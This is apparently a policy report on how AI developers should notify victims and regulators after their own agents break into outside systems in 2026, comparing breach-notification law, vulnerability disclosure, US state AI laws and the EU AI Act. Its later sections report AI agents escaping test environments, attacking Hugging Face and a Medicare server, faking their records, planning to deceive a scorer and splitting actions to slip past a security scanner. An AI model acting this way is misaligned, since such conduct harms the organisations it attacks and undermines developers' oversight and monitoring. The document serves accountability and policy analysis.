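OpenAI says it waited the 29 days because it wanted to finish investigating and then give the agencies a detailed account. It now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings earlier. At a hearing in Sydney on 6 October, Kwon apologised and told the committee the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

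He promised that OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately and keep them updated, and said it was extending its search to tests going back to November 2025. OpenAI has also cut off live internet access in those research environments, where models now read stored copies of web pages. It had already followed the new approach to notification once, when it told the New South Wales government within 48 hours about another intrusion, probably the fire history case, according to The News' *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*. That is encouraging, but one prompt notice sent under intense scrutiny does not establish that OpenAI will keep its promise.

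OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged at the hearing that the decision to notify had been theirs, and both said they would welcome a law. Kwon said OpenAI had been trying to come up with a standard. There was no established one, and OpenAI had made a similar point about an earlier incident involving a wiki. SiliconANGLE reported at the time that the company was still notifying parties its models had affected in less significant ways. But the lack of a standard does not explain why OpenAI emailed a public inbox or why it did not follow up by telephone.

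Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, testified that the company had found no breaches of Australian government systems and would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner" if it had. In July, Anthropic sent notifications three days after identifying its incidents, which supports his claim. Anthropic was under no more legal pressure than OpenAI, so company practice explains the difference between them.

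### Why data breach law did not apply

Data breach laws exist to protect people whose personal information has reached the wrong hands, and they place the duty on the organisation that held it. The main regimes differ in their deadlines but share this design:

| Law | Who must give notice | To whom | When | What sets off the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | The controller, meaning the organisation that decides why and how to use the data | The data protection regulator | Without undue delay, where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk |
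| GDPR, Article 34 | The controller | The people concerned | Without undue delay | A breach likely to put those people at high risk |
| Australia's Notifiable Data Breaches scheme | The agency or company that holds the information | The privacy regulator and the people concerned | As soon as practicable, with up to 30 days to assess a suspected breach | Access to, disclosure of or loss of personal information that is likely to cause someone serious harm |
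| US state law, with California as the example | The business that owns or licenses the data | Affected residents, and the attorney general if there are more than 500 | Residents within 30 days of discovery, the attorney general within 15 days after that | Someone acquires unencrypted personal information without authorisation |

In the Medicare case, the Australian scheme probably imposed no duty on anyone. The agent took aggregate statistics and technical files, and aggregate statistics are not normally personal information because they do not identify anybody. If the agent had taken patient records, Services Australia would have had the duty, but in practice only after it had read OpenAI's email. The scheme does not require an intruder to contact the organisation it entered. This was a bigger obstacle than OpenAI's location, because the Privacy Act can apply to foreign companies that do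 business in Australia.

The GDPR would have led to much the same result in Europe. One could argue that a developer whose agent copies personal data becomes a controller of that copy, though the developer could reply that it never decided to collect anything. If the argument succeeded, Article 14 might require the developer to inform the people described in the data, usually within a month and with some exceptions. It would not oblige the developer to tell the organisation that has to repair its server.

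Every US state has a breach law, but their definitions of personal information vary. Most cover a name combined with something like a social security number, a driving licence number or bank details. California also covers a username or email address together with a password that opens an online account, so if an agent took customers' logins from a website, the site might have to tell those customers. A key that lets one server connect to another usually wouldn't count as personal information, although it may be far more useful to an intruder. In the breaches of 2026, such credentials were often the most dangerous thing the agents took.

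These laws do require one organisation to tell another about a breach in some cases. Under Article 33 of the GDPR, a processor (a company that handles data on a controller's behalf) must inform the controller of a breach without undue delay. California requires a business that maintains someone else's data to tell the owner immediately after discovering a breach. Both rules depend on an existing relationship between the two organisations, which OpenAI did not have with Services Australia. Lawmakers could close this gap by extending the processor's duty to anyone who operates an agent.

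American common law has another possible starting point for a duty to warn. Under a principle in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of US case law, a person who realises that their own act has created an unreasonable risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to prevent that harm. A warning is often the obvious way to do so. But an exposed password or a copied file seldom causes physical harm, so a court would have to extend the principle considerably to cover most of these intrusions.

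The Australian government has since announced a law that would require developers to notify it quickly of cybersecurity incidents (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

### How reporting a flaw differs from reporting an intrusion

Security researchers have a well-established process for reporting software flaws, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The person who finds a flaw first tells the software's maker privately. The maker confirms the flaw and prepares a fix, and the two agree when to publish. Many researchers set a deadline of about 90 days, after which they publish anyway, so that the maker cannot ignore them. Waiting to publish protects users, because criminals can exploit a published flaw until users have installed the fix.

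OpenAI followed this practice with JFrog, which makes the Artifactory server software that OpenAI's agents had compromised. Within about three weeks of OpenAI's private report, JFrog had released a new version. Willison noted that the release notes listed eight flaws credited to OpenAI's staff, each with an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The process suited the situation because OpenAI was running the compromised server itself. OpenAI was therefore the first organisation entered through the flaw and already knew about it, and JFrog mainly needed technical details.

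The Medicare email followed the same pattern, but the case called for a different one because the agent had already used the flaw against Services Australia's system. Besides repairing the flaw, the agency needed to know what the intruder had read, changed and left behind, and whether its own passwords were safe. A team handling a vulnerability report can reasonably spend several days confirming it, because in most cases nobody has exploited the flaw yet. After an intrusion, a delay that long could give someone else time to use any stolen credentials.

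OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* commits the company to telling vendors and open-source maintainers about flaws it finds in their software. Its list of recipients does not include organisations whose systems an OpenAI agent has entered. The policy allows OpenAI to disclose a flaw without waiting for the usual process when there is credible evidence of active exploitation, or when disclosure is essential to protect third parties. An agent's use of a flaw against a live system is evidence of exploitation.

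When an agent has used a previously unknown flaw in a product, the developer has to send a vulnerability report to the maker and an account of the intrusion to the organisation whose system the agent entered. The maker may need weeks to produce a fix, but the organisation can disconnect the server the same day.

### What a useful notice contains

The notice first has to reach somebody who can act on it. Many organisations list a security contact in a file called security.txt on their websites, but the address may lead to a queue for vulnerability reports. After an intrusion, it is safer to telephone the security operations centre and then send a written notice to the head of security. If nobody answers, or the victim is a public body, the national cyber security centre can usually find the right person. When the agent has used an individual's account on a larger service, the developer may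 have to ask the service to pass the message on, as AISI did with GitHub.

A message claiming that an AI company has hacked the recipient looks like a hoax, so the developer should give the recipient a way to check it, such as a case number that staff will confirm when the recipient calls the company's published phone number.

The notice should give exact times, with the time zone, and the network addresses the traffic came from, so that the recipient can find the intrusion in its own logs and look for activity the developer has missed. The Medicare case shows how easily a date can shift by a day between countries. Some organisations keep detailed logs for only a few weeks or months, so after a delay of 83 days, as in that case, the relevant logs may be gone.

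The developer should separate the data it knows the agent accessed from the data it has ruled out and the data it has not yet checked. "We found no evidence" can describe either of the last two, and a busy reader will usually take it as reassurance. The recipient also needs a list of anything the agent created or changed, including files, accounts and scheduled jobs, and the name of a person who can read the agent's records and will answer the phone during the recipient's working day.

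Article 33 of the GDPR is a useful precedent for sending an incomplete notice, because it lets a controller supply missing details later. The required details include the nature of the breach, its likely consequences and a contact point.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August at the latest. On 13 August, OpenAI could have sent Services Australia a message like the one below. The account of the agent's actions follows what OpenAI later disclosed, but the attachments, protective steps and contact arrangements are illustrative.

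> **To:** Chief Information Security Officer, Services Australia, following our call to your Cyber Security Operation Centre
>
> **Copy:** Australian Signals Directorate
>
> **Subject:** An OpenAI agent entered your Medicare statistics server on 19 June
>
> An AI agent run by OpenAI entered the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service without authorisation between about 04:00 and 05:00 AEST on 19 June 2026 (18:00 to 19:00 UTC on 18 June). We found this while reviewing old training runs. The agent ran commands, read internal files and settings, and created at least one file. We attach the file's name and location, the network addresses the agent used and a record of its commands. We have found no access to patient records so far. We have not finished checking whether the agent obtained credentials, so we recommend replacing any that the server held and keeping your logs from June onwards. The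 way in may still be open, and we suggest taking the reporting interface offline until you have fixed it. We have blocked our research systems from contacting your service. Our incident lead has the agent's full records and will take your call at any hour on the number below. You can check that this message is genuine by calling the number on our website and quoting the case number. We will update you by 15 August, even if we have nothing new.

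A recipient could act on this within an hour. It could also act on the sentence about credentials before OpenAI knew whether any had been stolen, since replacing a few passwords unnecessarily would have done much less harm than leaving stolen ones in use.

### When the affected organisation does not know who entered

A developer can notify an affected organisation only if it knows what its agent did. Often the organisation sees the damage first and has nobody to ask. In May 2026 someone attacked RubyGems, the public registry for Ruby packages, and researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI agents. Such a link is useful to a registry but does not prove who was responsible. Outsiders can compare account names, uploaded code, addresses and timing with what they know of a developer's agents, but they need the developer's records to match those traces to a particular run and find out what the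 agent's instructions were.

Until then, the affected organisation has to assume that the intruder is hostile. It should revoke credentials, preserve its logs and warn its users, much as Hugging Face did before it knew whose agents were involved. It can also publish the addresses and account names the intruder used. A developer could then search its records for a particular address within a few hours of activity, which is far easier than Anthropic's open-ended search of 481 million transcripts. At present, an organisation that suspects an AI agent would have to write to every laboratory separately. A shared contact point could pass such questions to all of them at little cost, though a developer's denial would be only as reliable as its logs.

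Several researchers have proposed giving agents identifiers traceable to an operator. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues suggested giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier linked to information such as who is responsible for it and whether it has been involved in past incidents. They compared this to the serial numbers and registrations used for other products. A website's owner could then report an agent's behaviour to whoever is responsible for it, even without knowing anything else about the agent.

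Part of the technology already exists. Under a scheme called Web Bot Auth, which internet engineers are working to standardise, an operator publishes a public cryptographic key and signs each of its agent's requests with the matching private key. The website checks the signature against the published key. If they match, the request came from someone holding the operator's private key, which makes impersonation difficult. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests this way in 2025. The signature identifies the operator, and adding a run number that only the operator can interpret would identify the agent without exposing a customer's identity.

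The research agents of July were a harder case than a consumer product, because they launched much of their attack from an outside application whose requests would not have carried OpenAI's signature. In such a case, the signature is useful only if the network boundary adds it, outside the agent's control, to traffic on every route out, including the routes for software packages. It would then have marked the agents' traffic into the outside application. Hugging Face could have traced the attack to that application, and the application's owner could have traced it to OpenAI.

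Developers could take a simpler step and publish the address ranges of their research networks, as several already do for their web crawlers. That would have helped in the Medicare case only if the agent had connected directly, and an organisation that was not looking for such connections could still miss them.

Identifiers have drawbacks. Websites may block everything with a label, which would give operators a reason to leave the label off. A person running an open-weight model at home, or a researcher like the one in the WorkOS case, may never sign anything, so a victim could learn nothing from a missing signature. But identifiers would most help the victims of large developers and evaluators that were willing to identify themselves and had lost track of their agents, and these organisations were behind most of the known breaches of 2026.

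### How soon to send it

OpenAI waited so that its notice would be accurate, which is the most respectable reason for delay. A mistaken notice can send the recipient's staff looking for a problem they do not have, or cause them to overlook one they do. But the Medicare email was still wrong about credentials after a wait of at least 29 days. Services Australia would have been better off with an early notice that left the question of credentials open.

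Unpatched flaws are a good reason to delay publication, because the delay can protect the victim while it repairs its systems. OpenAI's framework for public reports on misbehaving models, published on 16 September, puts cases that affect a third party on a "Slow Track", and Tom's Hardware suggested that this was why the Australian case was missing from the first batch. But the victim cannot begin repairs until it knows about the flaw, so a longer delay in publication strengthens the case for a prompt private notice. The notice could leak, but the developer can reduce that risk by giving technical details over the telephone or in an encrypted file.

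False alarms are a more serious objection to very early notice. Since most alarms are false, a developer that passed all of them on would soon have its messages ignored. The time limit should therefore start when a person confirms that an agent probably acted on an outside system without permission. The developer does not need to know the motive, the full route or what data the agent took by that point. A large review can turn up many cases at once, and OpenAI's covered billions of runs. The developer should then first contact the organisations whose credentials or servers are at risk, and report the minor cases later.

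Lawyers may worry that an early notice will be treated as an admission. An Australian parliamentary committee has proposed a partial solution, described in Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). Regulators could not base penalties on what a company must tell certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity, although they could still investigate independently. But this might not stop an affected organisation from using a notice it receives as evidence when suing the developer, so a company's lawyers might still advise it to say as little as possible to the people who most need the information. A law could extend the protection to these notices while leaving the victim free to sue on other evidence.

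Police sometimes ask a company to delay disclosing a breach while they pursue a suspect, and US state breach laws generally allow this. This reason for delay seldom applies when the intruder is the developer's own agent, because no suspect is likely to flee.

OpenAI took 48 hours to give notice in the New South Wales case and Anthropic took three days in July, which suggests that a limit of about three days after confirmation is practical. If OpenAI had met that limit counting from 12 August, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days before the email arrived. That would still have been 57 days after the intrusion, a delay that only earlier detection could have shortened.

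## Reporting to authorities in the United States

Three American states have passed laws requiring AI developers to report certain serious events to a public authority. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and Illinois' Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) take effect in 2027, so only California's law could have applied to the breaches of 2026. A state official said it did not cover the intrusion into Hugging Face.

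### Who has to report

All three laws apply to "frontier developers". SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion). Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by training in stages. The same threshold appears in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), which contains the RAISE Act's definitions, and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the text of SB 315 before its final passage. Developers seldom publish their training totals, but the largest companies' best models very probably exceed the threshold.

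SB 53's reporting duty covers models that a developer uses only internally, and a report must state whether the incident involved internal use. OpenAI would not have been exempt just because it never meant to release the research model behind most of the July attack.

Organisations that only run or test someone else's model have no duty to report. AISI and Irregular were in this position, as was the researcher whose agent entered WorkOS. The model's developer would have to report once it discovered a qualifying incident, but the evaluator may hold the only records of what happened.

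The laws place extra duties on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. These duties include publishing a safety framework and sending the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but all three laws penalise only the large ones for failing to do so. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could train a model above the threshold, stay silent about an incident and face no fine under any of the three laws.

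| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027, with safety frameworks from 2028 |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after concluding that an incident occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe it did | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred |
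| Deadline if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | The same | The same |
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Public access | None to individual reports; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | None to individual reports; anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | None to individual reports; anonymised yearly summary from 2029 |
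| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The New York deadlines come from the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) and the penalties from Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the enacted Illinois law kept the 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines. In the earlier text, the 2028 date applies to frameworks and audits, not incident reports, and Fischer and Presta say the law starts at the beginning of 2027, although the law firm's summary could be read as postponing incident reporting to 2028 too.

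In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour deadline runs from when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so the developer cannot postpone it by delaying its conclusion. California's SB 53 allows 15 days from "discovering" an incident but does not define "discovering". If the Medicare intrusion had been reportable and the deadline had run from 12 August, when OpenAI's security team had it on record, a report would have been due by 15 August in New York and Illinois and by 27 August in California.

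An intrusion in another country can still be reportable under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because neither law requires the victim to be American. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), the RAISE Act applies only to models developed or operated at least partly in New York, while SB 53 has no equivalent limit.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

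The three laws share one definition of a critical safety incident, almost word for word. It has four limbs, and an event that fits any one of them qualifies:

- **Model weights.** Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophe.** Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
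- **Loss of control.** A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception.** A frontier model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer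 or user. In July, OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack and evaded control, but the harm was below the thresholds for deaths, injuries and property damage.

The categories for model weights and loss of control always require death or bodily injury, though a minor injury to one person is enough. The catastrophe category can apply without casualties if the property damage is large enough. The deception category requires no harm, so it is the only one that could cover a near miss.

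Read literally, the 24-hour deadline applies only when an event that is already a critical safety incident also threatens life. If an agent gained control of a hospital's drug pumps and staff disconnected it before it hurt anyone, these laws would not require the developer to report the event, despite the imminent danger, unless the model had also deceived the developer.

### The definition applied to Hugging Face and Medicare

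| Limb | Does it require death or injury? | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | Not met, because nobody was hurt | Not met, for the same reason |
| Catastrophe | No, if property damage exceeds $1 billion | Not met: no casualties, and known costs far below the threshold | Not met: no casualties or large losses |
| Loss of control | Yes | Not met: OpenAI arguably lost control, but without injury | Not met, for the same reason |
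| Deception | No | Arguable | Not met on the published facts |

The law defines catastrophic risk by its scale, using figures of 50 people and $1 billion. A lawyer could argue that the catastrophe provision covers any harm once a model has evaded control and attacked someone, but that reading would make those figures nearly meaningless.

The deception limb is harder to rule out in the Hugging Face incident. The agents got out mainly by exploiting software flaws, which is different from deceiving the people who built the barriers. But they also wanted to deceive the scorer they expected to check their work, and some faked parts of their records. In both cases they would have misled OpenAI.

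It is less clear that the agents were trying to subvert OpenAI's "controls or monitoring". A scorer grades a test and does not normally restrain a model. The agents had in mind a scorer that would look for cheating, which is more like a monitor, but OpenAI's test had no such scorer. The faked records are better evidence, because monitors and staff rely on them. OpenAI said the tampering it observed did not change its monitors' logs, but that may not settle the matter, because the definition covers techniques used "to subvert" controls, and a model can use a technique for that purpose and fail.

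The exception for tests would probably not help OpenAI. ExploitGym was not designed to find out whether a model would deceive its developer.

The hardest requirement to satisfy is "materially increased catastrophic risk". The deception itself has to demonstrate the increase, and what looked like small trials of faking a record demonstrate much less than the attack did. A regulator could argue that the hacking ability the agents showed might do damage on the scale the law describes if it were used against a hospital network or a payment system, but that argument relies on the attack rather than the deception. The law also gives no baseline for measuring an increase.

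Because of this requirement, the Hugging Face intrusion is not a clear case on the public evidence. LawAI, an AI law research institute, similarly called the answer "far from clear" under all three laws.

The Medicare intrusion is easier to classify. Nothing published suggests that the model hid its actions from OpenAI. The classification would probably have been the same if the model had copied a million patients' medical files. A loss of privacy is not a bodily injury, and property damage, which under the laws includes damage to intangible property, would have to exceed $1 billion.

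### Has any breach met the bar?

Fischer and Presta write that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition. The other breaches of 2026 mostly support their view. Nobody is known to have been injured, and although Claude attacked outside systems in Anthropic's four incidents, nothing published suggests that it was deceiving Anthropic's monitors.

In AISI's case, an agent used invented identities to try to get malicious code past a volunteer. This was deception, but the definition covers only deception of the developer. It also covers only the developer's own controls, so its deception provision would not apply to a model that tricked an outside evaluator's monitors and escaped. This is a serious omission because outside evaluators run some of the riskiest tests.

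The closest match may be the OpenAI model that got past a security scanner by splitting a forbidden action into innocent-looking steps, which is plausibly a deceptive technique. The scanner was OpenAI's own control. The model was doing ordinary work, so the exception for tests would not apply. But the link to a catastrophe again seems to be missing, since getting past one scanner is weak evidence of a danger to more than 50 people.

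Fischer and Presta's statement is therefore correct, but only because it includes the word "clearly". Saying that no breach has met the definition would go too far, because most of the evidence on deception is in transcripts that only the developers and a few invited investigators have read.

Some fairly small changes in the facts would have created a clear duty to report. If OpenAI's agents had used the monitoring tool's credentials, which they obtained on 19 July, to feed the tool false data so that they could continue the attack, the deception would have been plain and its connection with the danger would have been much stronger. If an agent had disrupted a hospital's systems and this had injured one patient, the loss-of-control limb would probably have applied. A malicious package like the one Claude published could conceivably cause more than $1 billion in damage if it reached many thousands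 of companies.

The developer is the first to decide whether an event qualifies, and it has reasons to conclude that the event does not. A fine of up to $1 million is small for a company with revenue above $500 million, and SB 53 does not prevent the attorney general from using a report against the company that filed it. But the report stays out of public records, the form requires only a short statement, and the developer can amend it later. A cautious developer would report a case as borderline as the Hugging Face incident.

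### What California has received

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Mission Local). *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (The Next Web) also reports, citing Politico, that the incident fell outside the state's disclosure rules.

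Snow gave his view 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their full accounts, and before the evidence about the faked records and the scorer became public. That evidence makes the deception limb arguable. Cal OES may have known more than the public did, and it may still have been right, but there is no public sign that the state reconsidered the question after 26 August.

No report to Cal OES about a critical safety incident appears to have become public by the end of November. The office may still have received some, because SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law and, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, developers can submit them confidentially. OpenAI could have reported the July intrusion voluntarily without outsiders learning of it.

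The first yearly summary is due from 1 January 2027 and will contain only anonymised, combined information. If Cal OES has received only one or two reports, it will be hard to describe them usefully without revealing which company filed them.

Members of the public can also report, so an affected organisation such as Hugging Face could use this route. Cal OES must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. A victim would also struggle to explain why an event qualifies, since it rarely knows whether a model deceived its developer. Employees who manage these risks are more likely to know. SB 53 protects them from retaliation if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. An employee worried about a smaller breach would have to look for protection in other laws.

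New York nearly adopted a much wider duty. An earlier State Senate version of the RAISE Act required developers to report "safety incidents", including a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested and a critical failure of technical controls. The event had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but it did not have to involve injury or deception. The July intrusion would have had a good chance of qualifying. According to a National Law Review summary, control failures were still on the list before the final amendment. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. The amendment brought New York's definition into line with California's less than four months before OpenAI disclosed the July intrusion.

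New York's new office could fill some of that gap. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026), the office may consider additional reporting requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident. It probably could not use this power to cover events outside the statutory definition, because a regulation normally cannot change the statute it implements.

The yearly review of definitions in California's law covers only the terms that determine which models and developers the law applies to. It does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so any change to that definition depends on the legislature. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, considers it a mistake that California ended up with the narrower law. In August, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI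 has also asked the state to expand the law's safeguards.

### Federal reporting rules

No federal law places a general duty on AI developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that a company may have no clear obligation to disclose alarming behaviour found in testing unless it has led to something another law covers, such as a data breach or a loss for investors. A bill described in the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* would require some incidents to be reported even if they caused no harm, but it is not law. Two existing federal schemes come closest to a general duty, but neither was designed for incidents involving a developer's own AI agent.

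The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires certain organisations in sectors such as energy, health care and information technology to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. They must report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. The duty begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024, missed Congress's October 2025 deadline for the final version, and moved its target to May 2026.

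CIRCIA places the duty to report on the organisation that experiences the incident, which matters more to AI developers than the rule's status. Under the proposed rule, Hugging Face might have had to report the July intrusion, depending on its size and on whether CISA counted the company as part of a critical sector. OpenAI would not have had to report its agents' actions in the intrusion.

OpenAI would, however, have had to tell CISA that its own agents had compromised its network, if it met the rule's criteria and the damage counted as substantial. A full report might have led CISA to the attack on Hugging Face, but only because the agents had also attacked OpenAI. In the Medicare case, there is no sign that the model compromised OpenAI's systems, so CISA would probably have heard nothing.

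Since 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required public companies to disclose material cybersecurity incidents. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. After discovering an incident, a company must decide without unreasonable delay whether it is material. If it is, the company has four business days to file a public statement covering the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business. The US attorney general can allow a delay when disclosure would threaten national security or public safety.

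OpenAI was privately held in July, so the rule did not apply to it. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is listed, but it probably had no duty to disclose when Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. The SEC's definition covers incidents that endanger the listed company's own systems or information, and these attacks came from the laboratory's test and hit other companies. Even a much larger breach might not be material to investors in a company of Alphabet's size. According to Fischer and Presta, Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. If one of the three victims had been listed and seriously damaged, it would have had to disclose the incident.

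### Investigations

Authorities can also demand information. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law, and Merken and Scarcella note that it could act against a company that concealed known security weaknesses or made inaccurate claims about its safeguards. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that an industry-wide investigation was under way. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so the breach probably did not prompt it.

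The FTC can compel a company to produce documents and answer written questions, so it can learn far more than it would from a reporting form. It could ask for alert records, internal messages and the reasons for letting a test continue. It normally keeps this material confidential while it investigates, so the public may learn what the FTC found only if it brings a case or publishes a study.

In early September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. A senator cannot force a company to answer a letter, but a committee can subpoena it. Congress can also publish what it receives, so such an inquiry is more likely to produce a public record than an FTC investigation or a report to Cal OES.

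An investigation can go much deeper than a report, but investigators have to know what to ask about. Hawley's inquiry followed an intrusion that both companies had already made public. The public did not know about the Medicare case when the inquiry began, and questions only about Hugging Face might not have revealed it. A reporting duty is more useful than an investigation for breaches that nobody outside the company has heard of.

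### No duty to tell the affected organisation

None of these laws requires a developer to notify an affected third party. Reports under the three state laws go to state officials, who may pass them to other parts of government but have no stated duty to warn the organisation that the agent entered. Under CIRCIA, the affected organisation has to report, which it can do only if it already knows about the incident. An SEC filing is public, so a victim might read it, but it is meant for investors. The FTC and Congress can ask a developer why it did not warn a victim, but usually long after a warning would have helped.

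The 24-hour rule in the state laws comes closest. It requires the developer to contact an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, which could then warn the people in danger. The rule applies only when a critical safety incident threatens death or serious physical injury, which none of the known breaches appears to have done.

If OpenAI had voluntarily reported the Medicare intrusion to Cal OES on 13 August, California officials would have known about it four weeks before anyone at Services Australia did, and SB 53 would not have required them to pass the warning on.

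## Reporting under the EU AI Act

OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission, the EU's executive, about their July incidents before telling the public. Commission officials confirmed this on 31 July, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to report serious incidents involving the most capable models they sell in Europe, wherever the developer is based. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covered these incidents, because its definition of a serious incident does not mention cyberattacks and because it exempts much research and testing.

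### The duty and the definition

Article 55 of the Act applies to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A provider is, roughly, a company that develops a model and places it on the EU market. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Providers of these models must track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. They report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and where appropriate to national authorities.

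Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

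Unlike the American definition of catastrophic risk, this one sets no minimum for casualties or damage. But one of the four results must have happened, so a near miss does not count, however dangerous it was.

The definition dates from the Commission's 2021 proposal, which dealt mainly with AI systems used in products and services, such as medical devices or recruitment software. The legislators later added the rules for general-purpose models and reused the definition. This probably explains why it lists the harms a faulty product might cause and leaves out break-ins.

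### The deadlines in the Code of Practice

The Act doesn't say how many days "without undue delay" allows. For general-purpose models, the answer is in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted and the EU published on 10 July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security sets a deadline for each type of harm:

| Result of the model's involvement | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
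| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the copying out of model weights, whether by an intruder or by the model itself | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, infringement of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

Each period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The developer needs only a reasonable suspicion, not proof, that the model caused the harm. Infrastructure failures and cyberattacks have shorter deadlines than deaths, probably because they can still be spreading when the developer finds out.

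The initial report covers the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence of its involvement, the developer's response and any action the developer recommends to the authorities. If some of this information is missing, the developer records that and reports what it knows, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal. The developer updates the report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and files a final report within 60 days after that.

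Later reports must include an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns the developer has noticed, which can include data on near misses. The AI Office may therefore hear about near misses, but only as background to an incident serious enough to report.

OpenAI's reason for its delay in the Medicare case was that it wanted to finish investigating first, but the Code does not allow a delay for that reason. If the intrusion counted as a serious cybersecurity breach and the Act covered it, OpenAI's initial report was due by 17 August, five days after its security team recorded the intrusion.

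OpenAI had five days to report the Hugging Face intrusion, from 20 July, when it attributed the attack to its agents, to 25 July. It had given the Commission some information by 21 July, the date of its public statement. Anthropic had identified its three incidents by 24 July, so its deadline was 29 July at the latest. It told the Commission before it went public on 30 July, so it may have just met the deadline or missed it by a day. It is unclear whether either company's first message contained everything the Code requires in an initial report. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) reports that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report by 8 September.

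### Who has signed, and what signing changes

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the Code, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic account of the Act's enforcement. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

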